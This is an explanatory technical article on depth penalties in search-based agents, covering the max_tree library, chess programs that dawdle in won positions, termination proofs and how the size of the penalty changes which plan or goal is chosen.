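# Depth penalties in search-based agents: how a small cost per step changes which plan and which goal is chosen

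## How a search agent scores plans, and where the penalty enters

A search-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by first working out where different sequences of actions would lead. Chess programs, route planners and many video game characters are examples. The program compares possible outcomes by assigning each one a number, called its utility, where higher is better.

Utility alone often fails to distinguish a quick plan from a slow one, because two plans that end in the same state have the same utility even if one takes two steps and the other fifty. A common correction is the depth penalty, which subtracts a small fixed amount, ε (epsilon), from a plan's utility for each action. The shorter of two equally good plans then scores higher. The penalty takes only a line or two of code, but its effects depend on how large ε is relative to the utilities and on how the program searches.

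### The search tree

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action turns one state into another. Starting from the present state, the program lists the available actions, computes the state each would produce, and then repeats this from each new state. The result is a search tree, a branching set of action sequences with the present state at its root. Each point in the tree is a node, and a node's depth is the number of actions between it and the root. Each node stands for a sequence of actions, so a state that can be reached by several routes can appear several times in the tree, possibly at different depths.

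The agent does all this before it acts. *3.1 Problem Solving as Search*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, describes search as computation that takes place solely inside the agent, unlike a robot's physical search for keys under cushions.

Search trees grow quickly with depth. The University of Washington's *CSEP 573 Lecture Notes 3* (2025) puts the number of moves available in a chess position at about 35, which gives about 1.5 million sequences of four moves. A chess program therefore has to limit how deep it searches, and this limit is called its horizon. If the game is not over at the horizon, the program has to estimate how good the position is. Because it then relies on estimates instead of known results, it can no longer guarantee the best play.

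The agent has to choose among the actions at the root, but the utilities may lie many levels down. The program therefore works backwards, giving each node the highest value among its children until the values reach the root. The Washington notes illustrate this with Pac-Man, who starts with 10 points and loses one per move until he eats a pellet. Going straight to the pellet takes two moves and leaves him with 8 points. If he steps the wrong way first, he can finish with at most 6. The node to the right of the root therefore gets the value 8 and the node to the left gets 6, so Pac-Man goes right.

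### Scoring the end state, and the formula

A program can score a plan by looking only at the final state, or by adding up the rewards from every step. If it looks only at the final state, earlier events affect the score only if they left a trace in that state. For example, a cleaning robot might earn 10 points for reaching a door and 1 point for each dirty tile it crosses. If the program adds up the rewards, a route over six dirty tiles scores 16 and a route over two scores 12. If it looks only at where the robot ends up, both routes score 10.

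Adding up rewards suits processes that never finish, because the agent may never reach a final state that can be scored (artint.info, *12.5 Decision Processes*). Rewards can also include the costs of actions. Many designs shrink later rewards with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay.

A depth penalty borrows one element of reward-summing for a program that otherwise scores only the end state. The program counts the steps and charges the same price for each:

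score = U(end state) − ε × depth

Here U is the utility and depth is the number of actions in the plan. A program that sums rewards gets the same score if each action gives a reward of −ε and reaching the end state gives a reward of U. In the Pac-Man game, U = 10 and ε = 1, so the direct route scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour scores 10 − 4 = 6.

A closely related formula appears in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) covers problems with soft goals, which have value but which a plan may leave unmet. It defines a plan's utility as the total utility of the soft goals that hold in its final state, minus the plan's cost. In classical planning that cost is the number of actions. If every action costs ε, this definition becomes the formula above. It also allows different actions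 to have different costs, which a uniform depth penalty does not.

### The penalty in max_tree

The open-source Rust library max_tree implements all of this in code short enough to follow line by line. It is useful here because the depth penalty is an explicit setting, `eps_depth`. The project is tiny, with 546 downloads recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *advancedresearch-max_tree*, an entry in a software index. Its documentation, Docs.rs' *Max Tree*, restricts it to research and warns against using it in any critical system.

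The documentation describes the penalty as off by default and gives 0.0000001 as an example of a value that activates it. But in the source listing, also under Docs.rs' *Max Tree*, the function that creates the settings has no default value for `eps_depth`, so the programmer has to pass zero to keep the penalty off. A comment beside the setting gives 0.000001 as its example, ten times the figure in the documentation.

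To use the library, a programmer supplies four functions that return the utility of a state, list the available actions, carry out an action in a simulated world, and undo that action. The library keeps a single copy of the world, applying and undoing actions as it moves around the tree. For each node, it stores data (including whatever it needs to undo the last action), a list of child nodes with the actions that lead to them, and a number named `max`.

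The function `utility_with_settings` applies the penalty. It calls the programmer's utility function and subtracts `eps_depth` times the node's depth from the result. The root has depth 0, so it has no penalty.

A second function, `sub_breadth`, builds the children of a node. It tries the actions in the order the programmer listed them, scores each resulting state one level deeper than the parent, and undoes the action before trying the next. A new child's `max` starts as its own score. If that score exceeds the parent's `max`, the function raises the parent's `max` to match.

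The function `full` then applies `sub_breadth` to every node down to the horizon. On the way back up it compares each child's `max` with its parent's once more, because the child's may have risen in the meantime. When it finishes, every node holds the highest score to be found at that node or anywhere below it:

max(node) = the largest of: the node's own score, and max(child) for each of its children

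This differs from the rule in the Washington notes, where a node from which play continues takes its value only from its children. In `max_tree` a plan may end at any node, so the search always compares stopping there with continuing. The deepest nodes lie at `max_depth` + 1, because `full` builds a node's children before it checks whether the node has reached `max_depth`. A programmer who wants plans of up to five actions therefore has to set `max_depth` to 4.

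The agent chooses with a short function, `optimal`, which goes through a node's children in order and returns the first whose `max` is greater than or equal to the node's own. After a full search, no child's `max` can exceed its parent's, so `optimal` returns the first child whose `max` equals the parent's. If there is no such child, the node's own score is higher than any below it, so the node is terminal and the agent stops there. To get a whole plan, the library applies `optimal` at the root, then at the child it returned, and so on down to a terminal node.

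### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a charging dock. The dock has utility 10 and everywhere else has utility 0. The robot reaches the dock in five actions if it turns left and two if it turns right. No actions are available once it has docked, and the programmer happens to have listed "left" before "right". The table gives the numbers for ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. The second value is far larger than those in the library's examples, to make the differences easy to see.

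| Node | Depth | Utility | Own score, ε = 0.1 | `max`, ε = 0 | `max`, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Left 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Left 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Left 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Left 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Left 5 (dock) | 5 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Right 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Right 2 (dock) | 2 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.8 |

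With ε = 0, the 10 at each dock node passes up its branch unchanged, so the start node and both of its children have a value of 10. `optimal` checks the left child first and, because its value is at least 10, returns it without checking the other. The robot therefore takes the five-step route. If the programmer had listed "right" first, the same code would have sent it by the two-step route. The order of the list, which the programmer probably never thought of as a preference, determines the route every time.

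With ε = 0.1, the left branch scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the right branch scores 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the start node's value is 9.8. Only the right child matches that value, so `optimal` returns it regardless of list order. The scores differ by 3ε because the left plan is three steps longer, and in exact arithmetic any ε between 0 and 5 produces the same choice. Above 5, even the two-step plan scores less than the 0 for staying put, so the robot doesn't move. With the documentation's ε of 0.0000001, the scores are 9.9999995 and 9.9999998. Two plans of equal utility and equal length would still tie, and list order would decide between them as before.

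The same comparison determines whether the robot keeps acting after it docks. Suppose it can wait at the dock, which keeps its utility at 10. With ε = 0, the waiting node scores the same as the arrival node, and since `optimal` accepts equality, the plan continues with pointless waits up to the horizon. With ε = 0.1, waiting one step scores 9.7 and arriving scores 9.8, so the arrival node is terminal and the plan ends there.

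These numbers can also be read as costs, with failure to reach the dock counted as one of them. Keyder and Geffner prove that the two readings always rank plans identically. Their construction adds a final step for each soft goal, which costs nothing if the plan has achieved the goal and the goal's full utility if it has not. For the robot, the two-step plan then costs 0.2, the five-step plan 0.5, and staying put 10. Subtracting each cost from 10 gives back the scores 9.8, 9.5 and 0. The translation lets designers use planners that can only minimise cost. In a test on 110 problems, one such planner found the best plan, or equalled it, almost nine times in ten, well ahead of three planners built specially for soft goals.

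### Plan length and computing time

The depth in the formula is the number of actions the agent would carry out in the world, not the amount of computation used to find them. A two-step plan has a penalty of only 2ε even if it took an hour to compute.

In max_tree, the penalty does not affect how long a full search takes. `full` does not use scores to decide whether to continue, so it builds the same tree for every value of ε. For the robot, that tree has seven nodes below the root, with or without the penalty. The `max_depth` setting and an optional memory cap limit the search. The penalty can affect how long a greedy search takes, which follows only one branch.

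To make an agent economise on thinking, researchers penalise the thinking itself. artint.info's *1.5 Agent Design Space* gives an example in which the agent's best available action improves the longer it computes, while a penalty grows in proportion to the delay. The agent does best to compute for about 2.5 time units and then act. If it computes past 4.3, it ends up worse off than if it had acted on its first guess. Deciding how much to reason is called *metareasoning*. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), every computation carries the same penalty, λ, and stopping to act carries none. λ therefore looks much like ε, except that it applies to steps of thought. Deciding how long to think also takes time, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that this opens an infinite regress. A depth penalty avoids this difficulty.

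*Learning in Real-Time Search* (2011) distinguishes execution cost, the cost of the actions taken, from planning cost, the number of states the agent considers before taking an action. Adding them requires a conversion factor, the "planning speed". The paper measures how much worse a route is than the best one by the percentage of extra execution cost. By that measure, the robot's five-step route is 150% worse than its two-step route, although the search considered the same seven nodes in either case.

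The designer would have to shorten the search horizon to make the robot decide sooner. With `max_depth` at 1, the search covers plans of up to two actions and builds four nodes instead of seven. The five-step route is then beyond the horizon, so its branch returns 0 and the robot turns right even with ε = 0.

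## Deciding whether a penalty is needed: agents that can win but do not finish

Without a penalty, the warehouse robot took the long way to its dock but still arrived. A robot that replans, searching again after each action instead of following one stored plan, may never arrive. Suppose the dock is two actions away, the robot can also wait, and the search covers plans of up to five actions. With ε = 0, waiting once and then driving to the dock scores 10, the same as driving there directly. The programmer listed "wait" first, so the robot breaks the tie by waiting. It is then still two actions from the dock, so the next search gives the same result and it waits again.

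If the robot followed a stored plan instead of replanning, it would reach the dock. That plan is three waits followed by two moves, because a fourth wait would put the dock beyond the horizon. When the robot replans after each action, the horizon moves one action later each time, so it can keep waiting. With a penalty of ε = 0.1 per step, the direct route scores 9.8 and the route with one wait scores 9.7, so the robot sets off at once.

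### Winning moves that never win

A chess program has to replan because it cannot know what its opponent will play. David Eppstein describes how replanning can go wrong in the UC Irvine course notes *Strategy and board game programming* (1999). In his example, White's king is on d6, Black's is on e8, and White can give checkmate immediately by moving the queen to e7. All but one of White's other moves also win, but more slowly.

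Suppose the program moves its king to e6 instead. Black's king can go to d8 or f8, and White can mate it on either square. But if it goes to d8, White's king can step back to d6, and Black's king can return to e8. Both of White's moves keep the win, but the position is back where it started and White is no closer to mate. If this continues, Black can claim a draw once the position has occurred three times.

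This happens because the program gives every won position the same value. Eppstein fixes it by changing one line of the search to return WIN − ply for a won game instead of the constant WIN. Here ply is the number of moves, counting both players', between the present position and the end of the game. Lost games get the negative of this score, and a program that stores scores for reuse has to correct them for ply. With WIN set at 1000, the queen move mates immediately and scores 999, while the king move leads to mate at the third ply and scores 997, so the program plays the queen move.

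This is a depth penalty with ε = 1, but Eppstein's code applies it only to finished games, whereas max_tree applies its penalty to every node. If the search reaches its horizon before the game ends, the program uses its ordinary estimate of the position without a penalty, so the penalty favors faster wins only when they fall within the horizon.

### A strong chess model that wandered

The same fault appeared 25 years later in a much stronger player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to play chess without search. The training data came from 10 million human games, and Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine, supplied a win percentage for each legal move. The networks learned to predict these percentages, and the program played the move with the highest prediction. The largest network reached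 a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual score. The researchers converted these reports to 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in ten got the same label. The networks also used 128 equal bins for win percentages, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, so several moves in a very strong position could land in the top bin even without a forced mate.

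As a result, the program sometimes played almost at random in positions it had already won. In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest network could force mate in three by moving a knight to h6. It moved a knight to d6 instead, which forced mate in five. The two extra moves would matter little if the program then carried out the longer mate, but it had no record of its earlier moves, so it might begin a different mate on each turn. Each additional move was another chance to blunder, and the program sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won.

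Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why their largest network did much worse against other programs, where it was rated 2299, than against humans. Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, which gives the network time to make a mistake. The researchers offer two other explanations and did not test which is right.

Their workaround applies when the network rates all of its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish also rates them that highly, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. This works, but it brings back the search engine that the network was meant to do without. Stockfish's count of moves to mate already provided the missing information. Labels that fell slightly as that count rose would have kept the two knight moves in the right order.

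### Why a positive penalty forces progress

Under certain assumptions, a short proof shows that any ε above zero prevents a search-based agent from wandering forever. Let V(s) be the best score, after the penalty, of any plan the search covers from state s, including the plan with no actions.

Suppose the best plan from s contains at least one action. The agent carries out the first action and arrives in a new state, s′. The rest of the plan is still available from there. It ends in the same state as before but is one action shorter, so it scores ε more than the whole plan did. The new search may turn up something better, but it cannot do worse than this remainder. Therefore:

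V(s′) ≥ V(s) + ε

Every action the agent takes raises its best available score by at least ε. No score can exceed the highest utility in the problem, U_max, so the agent must stop after at most this many actions:

(U_max − V(start)) / ε

For the robot two steps from its dock, the bound is (10 − 9.8) / 0.1 = 2 actions, which is the number it needs. The agent also never revisits a state, because V depends only on the state and has risen since the last visit. With ε = 0, the same argument guarantees only that V never falls, so the waiting robot can wait forever while V stays at 10.

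The agent can change its plan along the way. As it moves, new states come within its horizon and it may switch to a better target, but only if the new plan scores at least as well as the rest of the old one. The argument also holds against an opponent when the win is forced. Even the best defence cannot delay the mate beyond the move already calculated, so Eppstein's program gains at least 2 points between one of its own turns and the next.

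The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Actions always have the effect that the agent's model predicts. If an action can fail, the agent may end up somewhere from which the rest of the plan is unavailable.
- Utility depends only on the state, does not change over time, and has an upper limit. Without a limit, the agent could chase ever higher utilities indefinitely.
- The search examines every plan up to a horizon that does not shrink. A search that samples plans, or follows only one branch, can miss the remainder of its own previous plan.
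- Every action costs at least ε, including waiting, and the arithmetic is exact.

The proof also does not show that the agent stops at the goal. When ε is above 5, the robot satisfies every assumption but never leaves its starting place.

Mathematicians have met the same difficulty in *stochastic shortest path problems*, where an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and its actions may have partly random results. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, describes "zero-cycles", which are loops that add no cost. An agent that keeps following such a loop never reaches the goal, yet its total cost never grows. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016) gives a minimal example in which an agent at a single location can stay put at a cost of 0 or move to the goal at a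 cost of 1. Staying for ever has the lowest total cost. Adding any positive amount to the cost of both actions makes the total cost of staying for ever infinite, so the agent moves to the goal.

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) use a general form of this repair, raising every cost below ε to ε. Any policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that might never reach the goal then has infinite expected cost from at least one state, so it cannot be the best. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the cheapest policy that is certain to reach the goal. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) make the same kind of adjustment in *OPSRL-SSP* to extend their learning algorithm to problems with zero costs.

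Unlike the proof above, these results allow for chance. *Robust Shortest Path Planning* shows that when an opponent picks the outcome of each action, an added cost below some threshold always selects one of the best policies that reach the goal. Above the threshold, this is not guaranteed. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which adding the same amount to every cost changes which action is best, because longer routes incur that amount more times. A penalty meant only to make the agent finish can therefore also change the route it takes.

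### Stopping once the goal is reached

An agent without a penalty can also fail to stop. In the previous section, max_tree added pointless waits to a plan after the robot had docked. Replanning makes this worse. Suppose the robot is on the dock and can either wait or drive off. If it drives off, it can drive straight back. With ε = 0, leaving and returning gives a utility of 10, the same as staying. If "drive off" comes first in the list of actions, the agent chooses it, and the robot leaves the dock it has just reached. Whether it comes back again depends on list order, so it may never settle.

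The library's `update` function, which carries out the next action of a plan, returns nothing at a terminal node, and a program can use this as a signal to stop. With ε = 0, the program never gets this signal at a goal that has an equally good successor. With ε = 0.1, a fresh search from the dock gives 10 for stopping there, 9.9 for waiting one step and 9.8 for leaving and returning. Stopping has the highest value, so the dock is terminal and the robot stops.

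This is usually what the programmer wants, but the penalty also creates new stopping places. The "terminal semantics" section of the documentation on Docs.rs warns that the library is unsafe to use until someone has checked what stopping would mean in the application. A comment in the code says that an agent can otherwise end up "stranded". For example, if a delivery robot's utility counts only delivered parcels, then the state just after the last delivery is terminal, even if the robot is blocking a fire exit with a flat battery. The program does not take another step because doing so would incur the penalty ε and gain nothing.

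The documentation suggests adding a term to the utility that estimates what the agent could still do from its final state. It also proposes a more philosophical condition, that reaching a goal is meaningful only if the agent could still go on to reach the goal it would have had if it were smarter. A programmer can hardly compute that, but can easily list the states in which the agent will stop and check whether each is a good one to end in. This check is worth repeating whenever ε is raised from zero.

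### Charging for actions when the goal is unknown

The agents discussed so far know, or can compute, where the goal is. In the 1990s Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons studied agents that have to find it by trial and error, and found that a penalty for each action has a large effect on how long the search takes.

Their main case was Q-learning, in which an agent stores an estimate, for each action in each state, of the total reward it can expect after taking that action. It always picks the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it replaces that action's estimate with the reward it just received plus the highest estimate in the new state. All the estimates start at zero.

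Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, compares two ways of rewarding such an agent. Under the *goal-reward representation*, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other action, with a discount factor that makes reaching the goal sooner worth more. Under the *action-penalty representation*, it receives −1 for every action and no added reward for reaching the goal. Both make the shortest route the best one, but the agent behaves very differently under each before it first finds the goal.

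Suppose an agent at a junction turns left, finds nothing, and later comes back. With goal rewards, it has learned nothing from the attempt. Its value for "left" is still 0, because it received 0 and the next state's values were all 0. If it breaks ties in a fixed order, it may circle forever. If it breaks them at random, it wanders, and the average number of actions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. With action penalties, its value for "left" drops to −1 after the first attempt, so it turns right the next time.

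Whitehead proved in 1991 that reinforcement learning could take exponential time, yet experimenters kept reporting that it worked well. Koenig and Simmons (1993) resolved this puzzle in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* by showing that a simple change in how the programmer sets up the task, penalizing each action, makes it manageable. With this penalty, they prove, the number of actions before the agent first reaches the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states, and in the worst case it does grow that fast. The result covers deterministic worlds in which the goal always remains reachable. To compare the two kinds of growth, 30 cubed is 27,000, while 2 to the power of 30 is about a billion.

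An agent with goal rewards does just as well without the penalty if all its estimates start at 1 instead of 0. Discounting then lowers the estimate for each action the first time the agent tries it, which marks the action as used, as the penalty does. Both changes work because the agent's estimates change with every step, so they serve as a rough memory of where it has been.

A search program like max_tree keeps no such memory, and a penalty does not help it explore. If nothing within the horizon has a higher utility than the current state, a positive ε makes every action score less than standing still, so the agent stops where it is. Its designer would have to extend the horizon or give the agent a measure of its distance to the goal.

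### When no penalty is needed

Some tasks end on their own. Eppstein's example is Othello, in which each move adds a piece to a board of 64 squares, so a game can last at most 64 moves. A program that always makes winning moves must therefore win eventually, and the Othello scores in UC Irvine's notes are not adjusted. The same is true of any task in which the agent can never return to an earlier state and can make only a limited number of moves. The program may still win later than it could have, so a designer who also cares about speed will want a penalty anyway.

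An agent that follows a stored plan to its end also needs no penalty to finish, provided the world behaves as predicted. A replanning agent doesn't need one either if every action uses some resource, such as fuel or time, and the agent's score subtracts that use. A discount factor can also replace the penalty if all the utilities are positive, because it makes a delayed success worth less than an immediate one.

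Other designs enforce progress separately from the score. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) considers a robot that replans at every step to collect rewards that appear and disappear around it. The robot also has a standing task, such as repeatedly visiting survey points while avoiding unsafe areas. If it only pursued rewards, it might postpone the task forever. Its program therefore computes in advance how far each state is from the next success in the task, and accepts only plans that ensure this distance eventually falls, though it may rise for a while if there is a reward worth collecting. A depth penalty would suit this robot badly, since its task has no last step.

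Some designers want the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal, however many steps it takes. A direct route and one that goes round a loop first then have equal value, as they did for the chess program. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) handles this by adding a step to the algorithm called "trap elimination", which builds a graph of the actions that currently look best and removes the traps from it. This doesn't change the agent's values, but it takes much more code than subtracting ε.

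## Sizing the penalty: when it breaks ties and when it changes the goal

A penalty large enough to change an agent's route can also change its destination. Suppose a robot can reach two goals. Goal A is worth 9 and lies 2 steps away, and goal B is worth 10 and lies 12 steps away. Without a penalty, the robot goes to B. With a penalty of ε = 0.2 per step, B scores 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 and A scores 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, so the robot goes to A.

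If ten extra steps use up time or battery that matters, A may well be the better goal. But if the designer added the penalty only to stop the robot from wasting steps, the robot now pursues the wrong goal, and people may not notice because it does so efficiently.

### The switching threshold

Take any two plans with utilities U₁ and U₂ and lengths d₁ and d₂. They have the same score when

U₁ − ε × d₁ = U₂ − ε × d₂

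Collecting the terms in ε gives ε × (d₁ − d₂) = U₁ − U₂. Dividing by the difference in length gives the switching threshold, the value of ε at which the choice passes from one plan to the other:

ε* = (U₁ − U₂) / (d₁ − d₂)

For B and A, the threshold is (10 − 9) / (12 − 2) = 0.1, which is the extra utility B provides for each extra step. The robot goes to B only when the penalty per step is smaller than this.

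The same formula gives the penalty above which the robot gives up. A and staying put score the same at a penalty of 9 / 2 = 4.5. B and staying put score the same at 10 / 12, or about 0.83, but that threshold never affects the choice, because A scores higher than B at any penalty above 0.1.

| ε | A: 9 − 2ε | B: 10 − 12ε | Staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 0 | B |
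| 0.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 | A and B tie |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 | A |
| 4.5 | 0 | −44 | 0 | A and staying put tie |
| 5 | −1 | −50 | 0 | Staying put |

With a penalty of exactly 0.1, max_tree would choose between A and B by their order in the list. With a penalty of exactly 4.5, it would still choose A, because `optimal` accepts equality.

A positive threshold exists only when the longer plan has the higher utility. If the longer plan has equal or lower utility, any positive ε makes the agent choose the shorter one, as with the warehouse robot's two routes to its dock. If the plans are equally long, the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, so only their utilities affect the choice.

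The threshold also depends on the robot's position. Suppose A and B lie in opposite directions. After one step towards B, B is 11 steps away and A is 3, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1 / 8 = 0.125. After one step towards A, it falls to 1 / 12, or about 0.083. Each step strengthens the choice the robot has already made, which helps a robot that replans keep to its goal. But two identical robots with ε = 0.11 can go to different goals because one of them started a single step nearer to B.

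Dividing a goal's utility by ε gives the most steps the agent will take to reach it when the alternative is to stay put and score 0. With ε = 0.2, the robot would travel up to 45 steps for A and 50 for B. With ε = 0.0000001, the value in max_tree's documentation, it would travel up to 90 million steps for A, if its horizon reached that far.

### Scores as straight lines

Each plan's score, plotted against ε, is a straight line. It starts at the plan's utility when ε = 0 and falls by the plan's length for each unit of ε. B starts at 10 and falls by 12 per unit, while A starts at 9 and falls by 2. Staying put is a flat line at 0.

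For any ε, the agent takes the plan whose line is highest. These highest points form the upper envelope, which follows B from 10 down to 8.8 at ε = 0.1, then A down to 0 at ε = 4.5, and then stays flat. Each bend in the envelope is a switching threshold. B also crosses the flat line at ε = 0.83, but A is higher there, so that crossing is not a threshold.

From left to right, the envelope can only get flatter, because a steep line that has fallen behind a shallower one never catches up. Since slope is length, the chosen plan can only get shorter as ε rises. The algebra takes two lines. Suppose the agent chooses plan 1 at a penalty ε₁ and plan 2 at a larger penalty ε₂. Then

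U₁ − ε₁d₁ ≥ U₂ − ε₁d₂ and U₂ − ε₂d₂ ≥ U₁ − ε₂d₁

Adding these and cancelling the utilities leaves (ε₂ − ε₁)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 0, so plan 1 is at least as long as plan 2. By the first inequality, plan 1 also has at least as much utility. Raising ε can therefore shorten the chosen plan and lower its utility, but never the reverse, as long as the agent searches the same set of plans.

Research on agents trained on several objectives at once also finds that the best behaviour changes as the weights change. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a cart mines two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The score is a weighted sum of the three quantities, so burning fuel is penalised much as steps are here. The possible weightings fall into seven regions, each with its own best behaviour. In one region, the fuel penalty is so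 large that the cart does best to collect nothing, just as the robot does best to stay put when the penalty is above 4.5.

### Good compromises that no penalty selects

A third goal, C, is worth 9.3 and is 8 steps away. It is worth more than A and is four steps closer than B, so one might expect an intermediate ε to select it.

No value of ε gives C the highest score, so its line is always below the upper envelope. C beats B only when ε is above (10 − 9.3) / (12 − 8) = 0.175, but it beats A only when ε is below (9.3 − 9) / (8 − 2) = 0.05. C comes closest to the top score at ε = 0.1, where it scores 8.5 and the other two score 8.8.

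The agent would choose C for some ε only if C were worth more than 9.6. Going from A to B adds 0.1 of utility per step, and C is six steps beyond A, so its break-even value is 9 + 0.6 = 9.6. If C were worth 9.7, the agent would choose it for any ε between 0.075 and about 0.117.

The size of the effect is easiest to see in Deep Sea Treasure, a small game long used to test learning agents. A submarine moves over a grid until it reaches one of ten treasures. Each time step subtracts 1 from a time score, and the treasure's value goes on a separate treasure score (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*). *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, with the richer treasures farther away. No treasure is both richer and nearer than another,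 so each of the ten is the best choice for some preference between treasure and time.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained an agent on this game with a weighted sum of the two scores. They tried 11 weightings, from all the weight on time to all the weight on treasure, and trained each for 400,000 steps. Averaged over ten trials, the weighted sum found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Another algorithm, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of combining the scores into one number, found nine.

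Finer weightings would not have helped. A weighted sum makes the same choices as a depth penalty whose ε is the weight on time divided by the weight on treasure, so the threshold formula applies. The nearest treasure is worth 1 at 1 step and the farthest 124 at 19 steps. If the agent adds up the scores without discounting, they tie at ε = 123 / 18, or about 6.83, where each scores roughly −5.8. The treasure worth 74, at 17 steps, scores about −42 there, and the lines of the other seven also run well below the tie. (Both leading scores are negative, but the submarine can't escape by staying put, since it pays for every time step until it finds something.)

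The difficulty comes from the treasure values. Cassimon and colleagues note that these vary between publications, and that one group changed them to make the problem convex, so that every treasure lies on the envelope. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* points out that a weighted sum can in principle find every treasure in that version. A designer who lists the utilities and lengths of the main plans can check in a few minutes whether each one lies on the envelope.

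If only long-run averages matter, the agent is right to reject C. Over many trips, a robot that went to A four times in ten and to B six times in ten would average 9.6 points and 8 steps, which beats C on utility at the same average length. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* therefore specifies that weighted sums miss *deterministic* policies in these regions, meaning policies with no random element. But a robot making one trip can't average A and B. If it has to arrive within ten steps, B is too far, and C is its best option.

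To select C, a designer needs a different rule. Shah and Jeewa also tested the Chebyshev function, which scores a plan by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, so the plan with the lowest score wins. Suppose the ideal is 10 points in 0 steps, with a weight of 1 per point and 0.1 per step. A falls short by 1 point and 2 steps, so its score is 1. B scores 1.2 because it takes 12 steps. C falls short by 0.7 points and 8 steps, so it scores 0.8 and wins. In the experiment, this rule did only slightly better than the weighted sum, finding three treasures out of ten, and it found fewer solutions than the weighted sum in a second game with three objectives. A search agent that scores every plan exactly would avoid the errors of learning, but the designer would still have to choose the ideal and the weights.

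### Keeping the penalty small enough to break only ties

Often the designer doesn't want a trade-off at all. The agent should pursue the most valuable goal and use length only to choose between equally valuable plans. A penalty does this if

ε × (largest difference in length) < smallest gap between distinct utilities

The proof has two cases. If two plans have different utilities, the better one leads by at least the smallest gap between distinct utilities, and the penalty can reduce that lead by at most ε times the largest difference in length. The better plan stays ahead if that maximum reduction is smaller than the smallest gap. If the utilities are equal, any positive ε favours the shorter plan.

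With A, B and staying put, the utilities are 9, 10 and 0, so the smallest gap is 1. The plan lengths run from 0 to 12 steps, so the largest difference is 12. Any ε below 1/12, or about 0.083, is therefore safe. The true threshold is 0.1, so the condition excludes some safe values. It does so because the smallest utility gap and the largest length difference come from different pairs of plans. The gap of 1 is between A and B, whose lengths differ by only 10 steps.

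Adding C shrinks the smallest gap to 0.3, between C and A, so the condition now requires ε below 0.025. The agent still goes to B for any ε below 0.1, but the stricter condition protects the whole ranking as well as the first place. If the way to B is blocked, the agent should go to C, but with ε = 0.07 it would go to A instead, because A scores 8.86 and C scores 8.74. Designers seldom know in advance which goals will be available, so the stricter condition is worth having.

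Nor do they usually know the lengths in advance. The horizon can stand in for the largest difference, because no plan in the search is longer than the horizon and none is shorter than zero:

ε < (smallest gap) / (horizon)

If the utilities are whole numbers and the agent searches 50 steps ahead, any ε below 0.02 is safe on any map. In `max_tree`, the limit is 1 divided by `max_depth` + 1. The programmer should recalculate the limit after extending the horizon, since a penalty that was safe at 50 steps may not be safe at 500.

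The condition fails when utilities can be arbitrarily close together, for example when utility measures something continuous such as battery charge or distance from a target. For any positive ε, one plan can be a step longer than another and have a utility higher by less than ε, so the penalty reverses their order. With ε = 0.0000001, a plan worth 80.00000005 ranks below a plan worth 80 that is one step shorter. Any single search compares a finite number of plans, so some ε would be small enough for that search, but the designer can't know that value before the search has run.

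If the agent passes over the most valuable plan for a shorter one, it gives up utility of at most ε times the difference in their lengths, and so at most ε times the horizon. With ε = 0.0000001 and a horizon of 100, the loss is at most 0.00001. The designer can set ε to the largest acceptable loss divided by the horizon. If no loss is acceptable, the designer can use lexicographic comparison instead, where length matters only when the utilities are exactly equal.

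### What happens when utilities change scale

Multiplying every utility in the example by 1,000 makes A worth 9,000 and B worth 10,000. The robot's preferences stay the same, and without a penalty it would act exactly as before. But the threshold between A and B rises from 0.1 to 1,000 / 10 = 100, and the robot now gives up on A at a penalty of 4,500 instead of 4.5.

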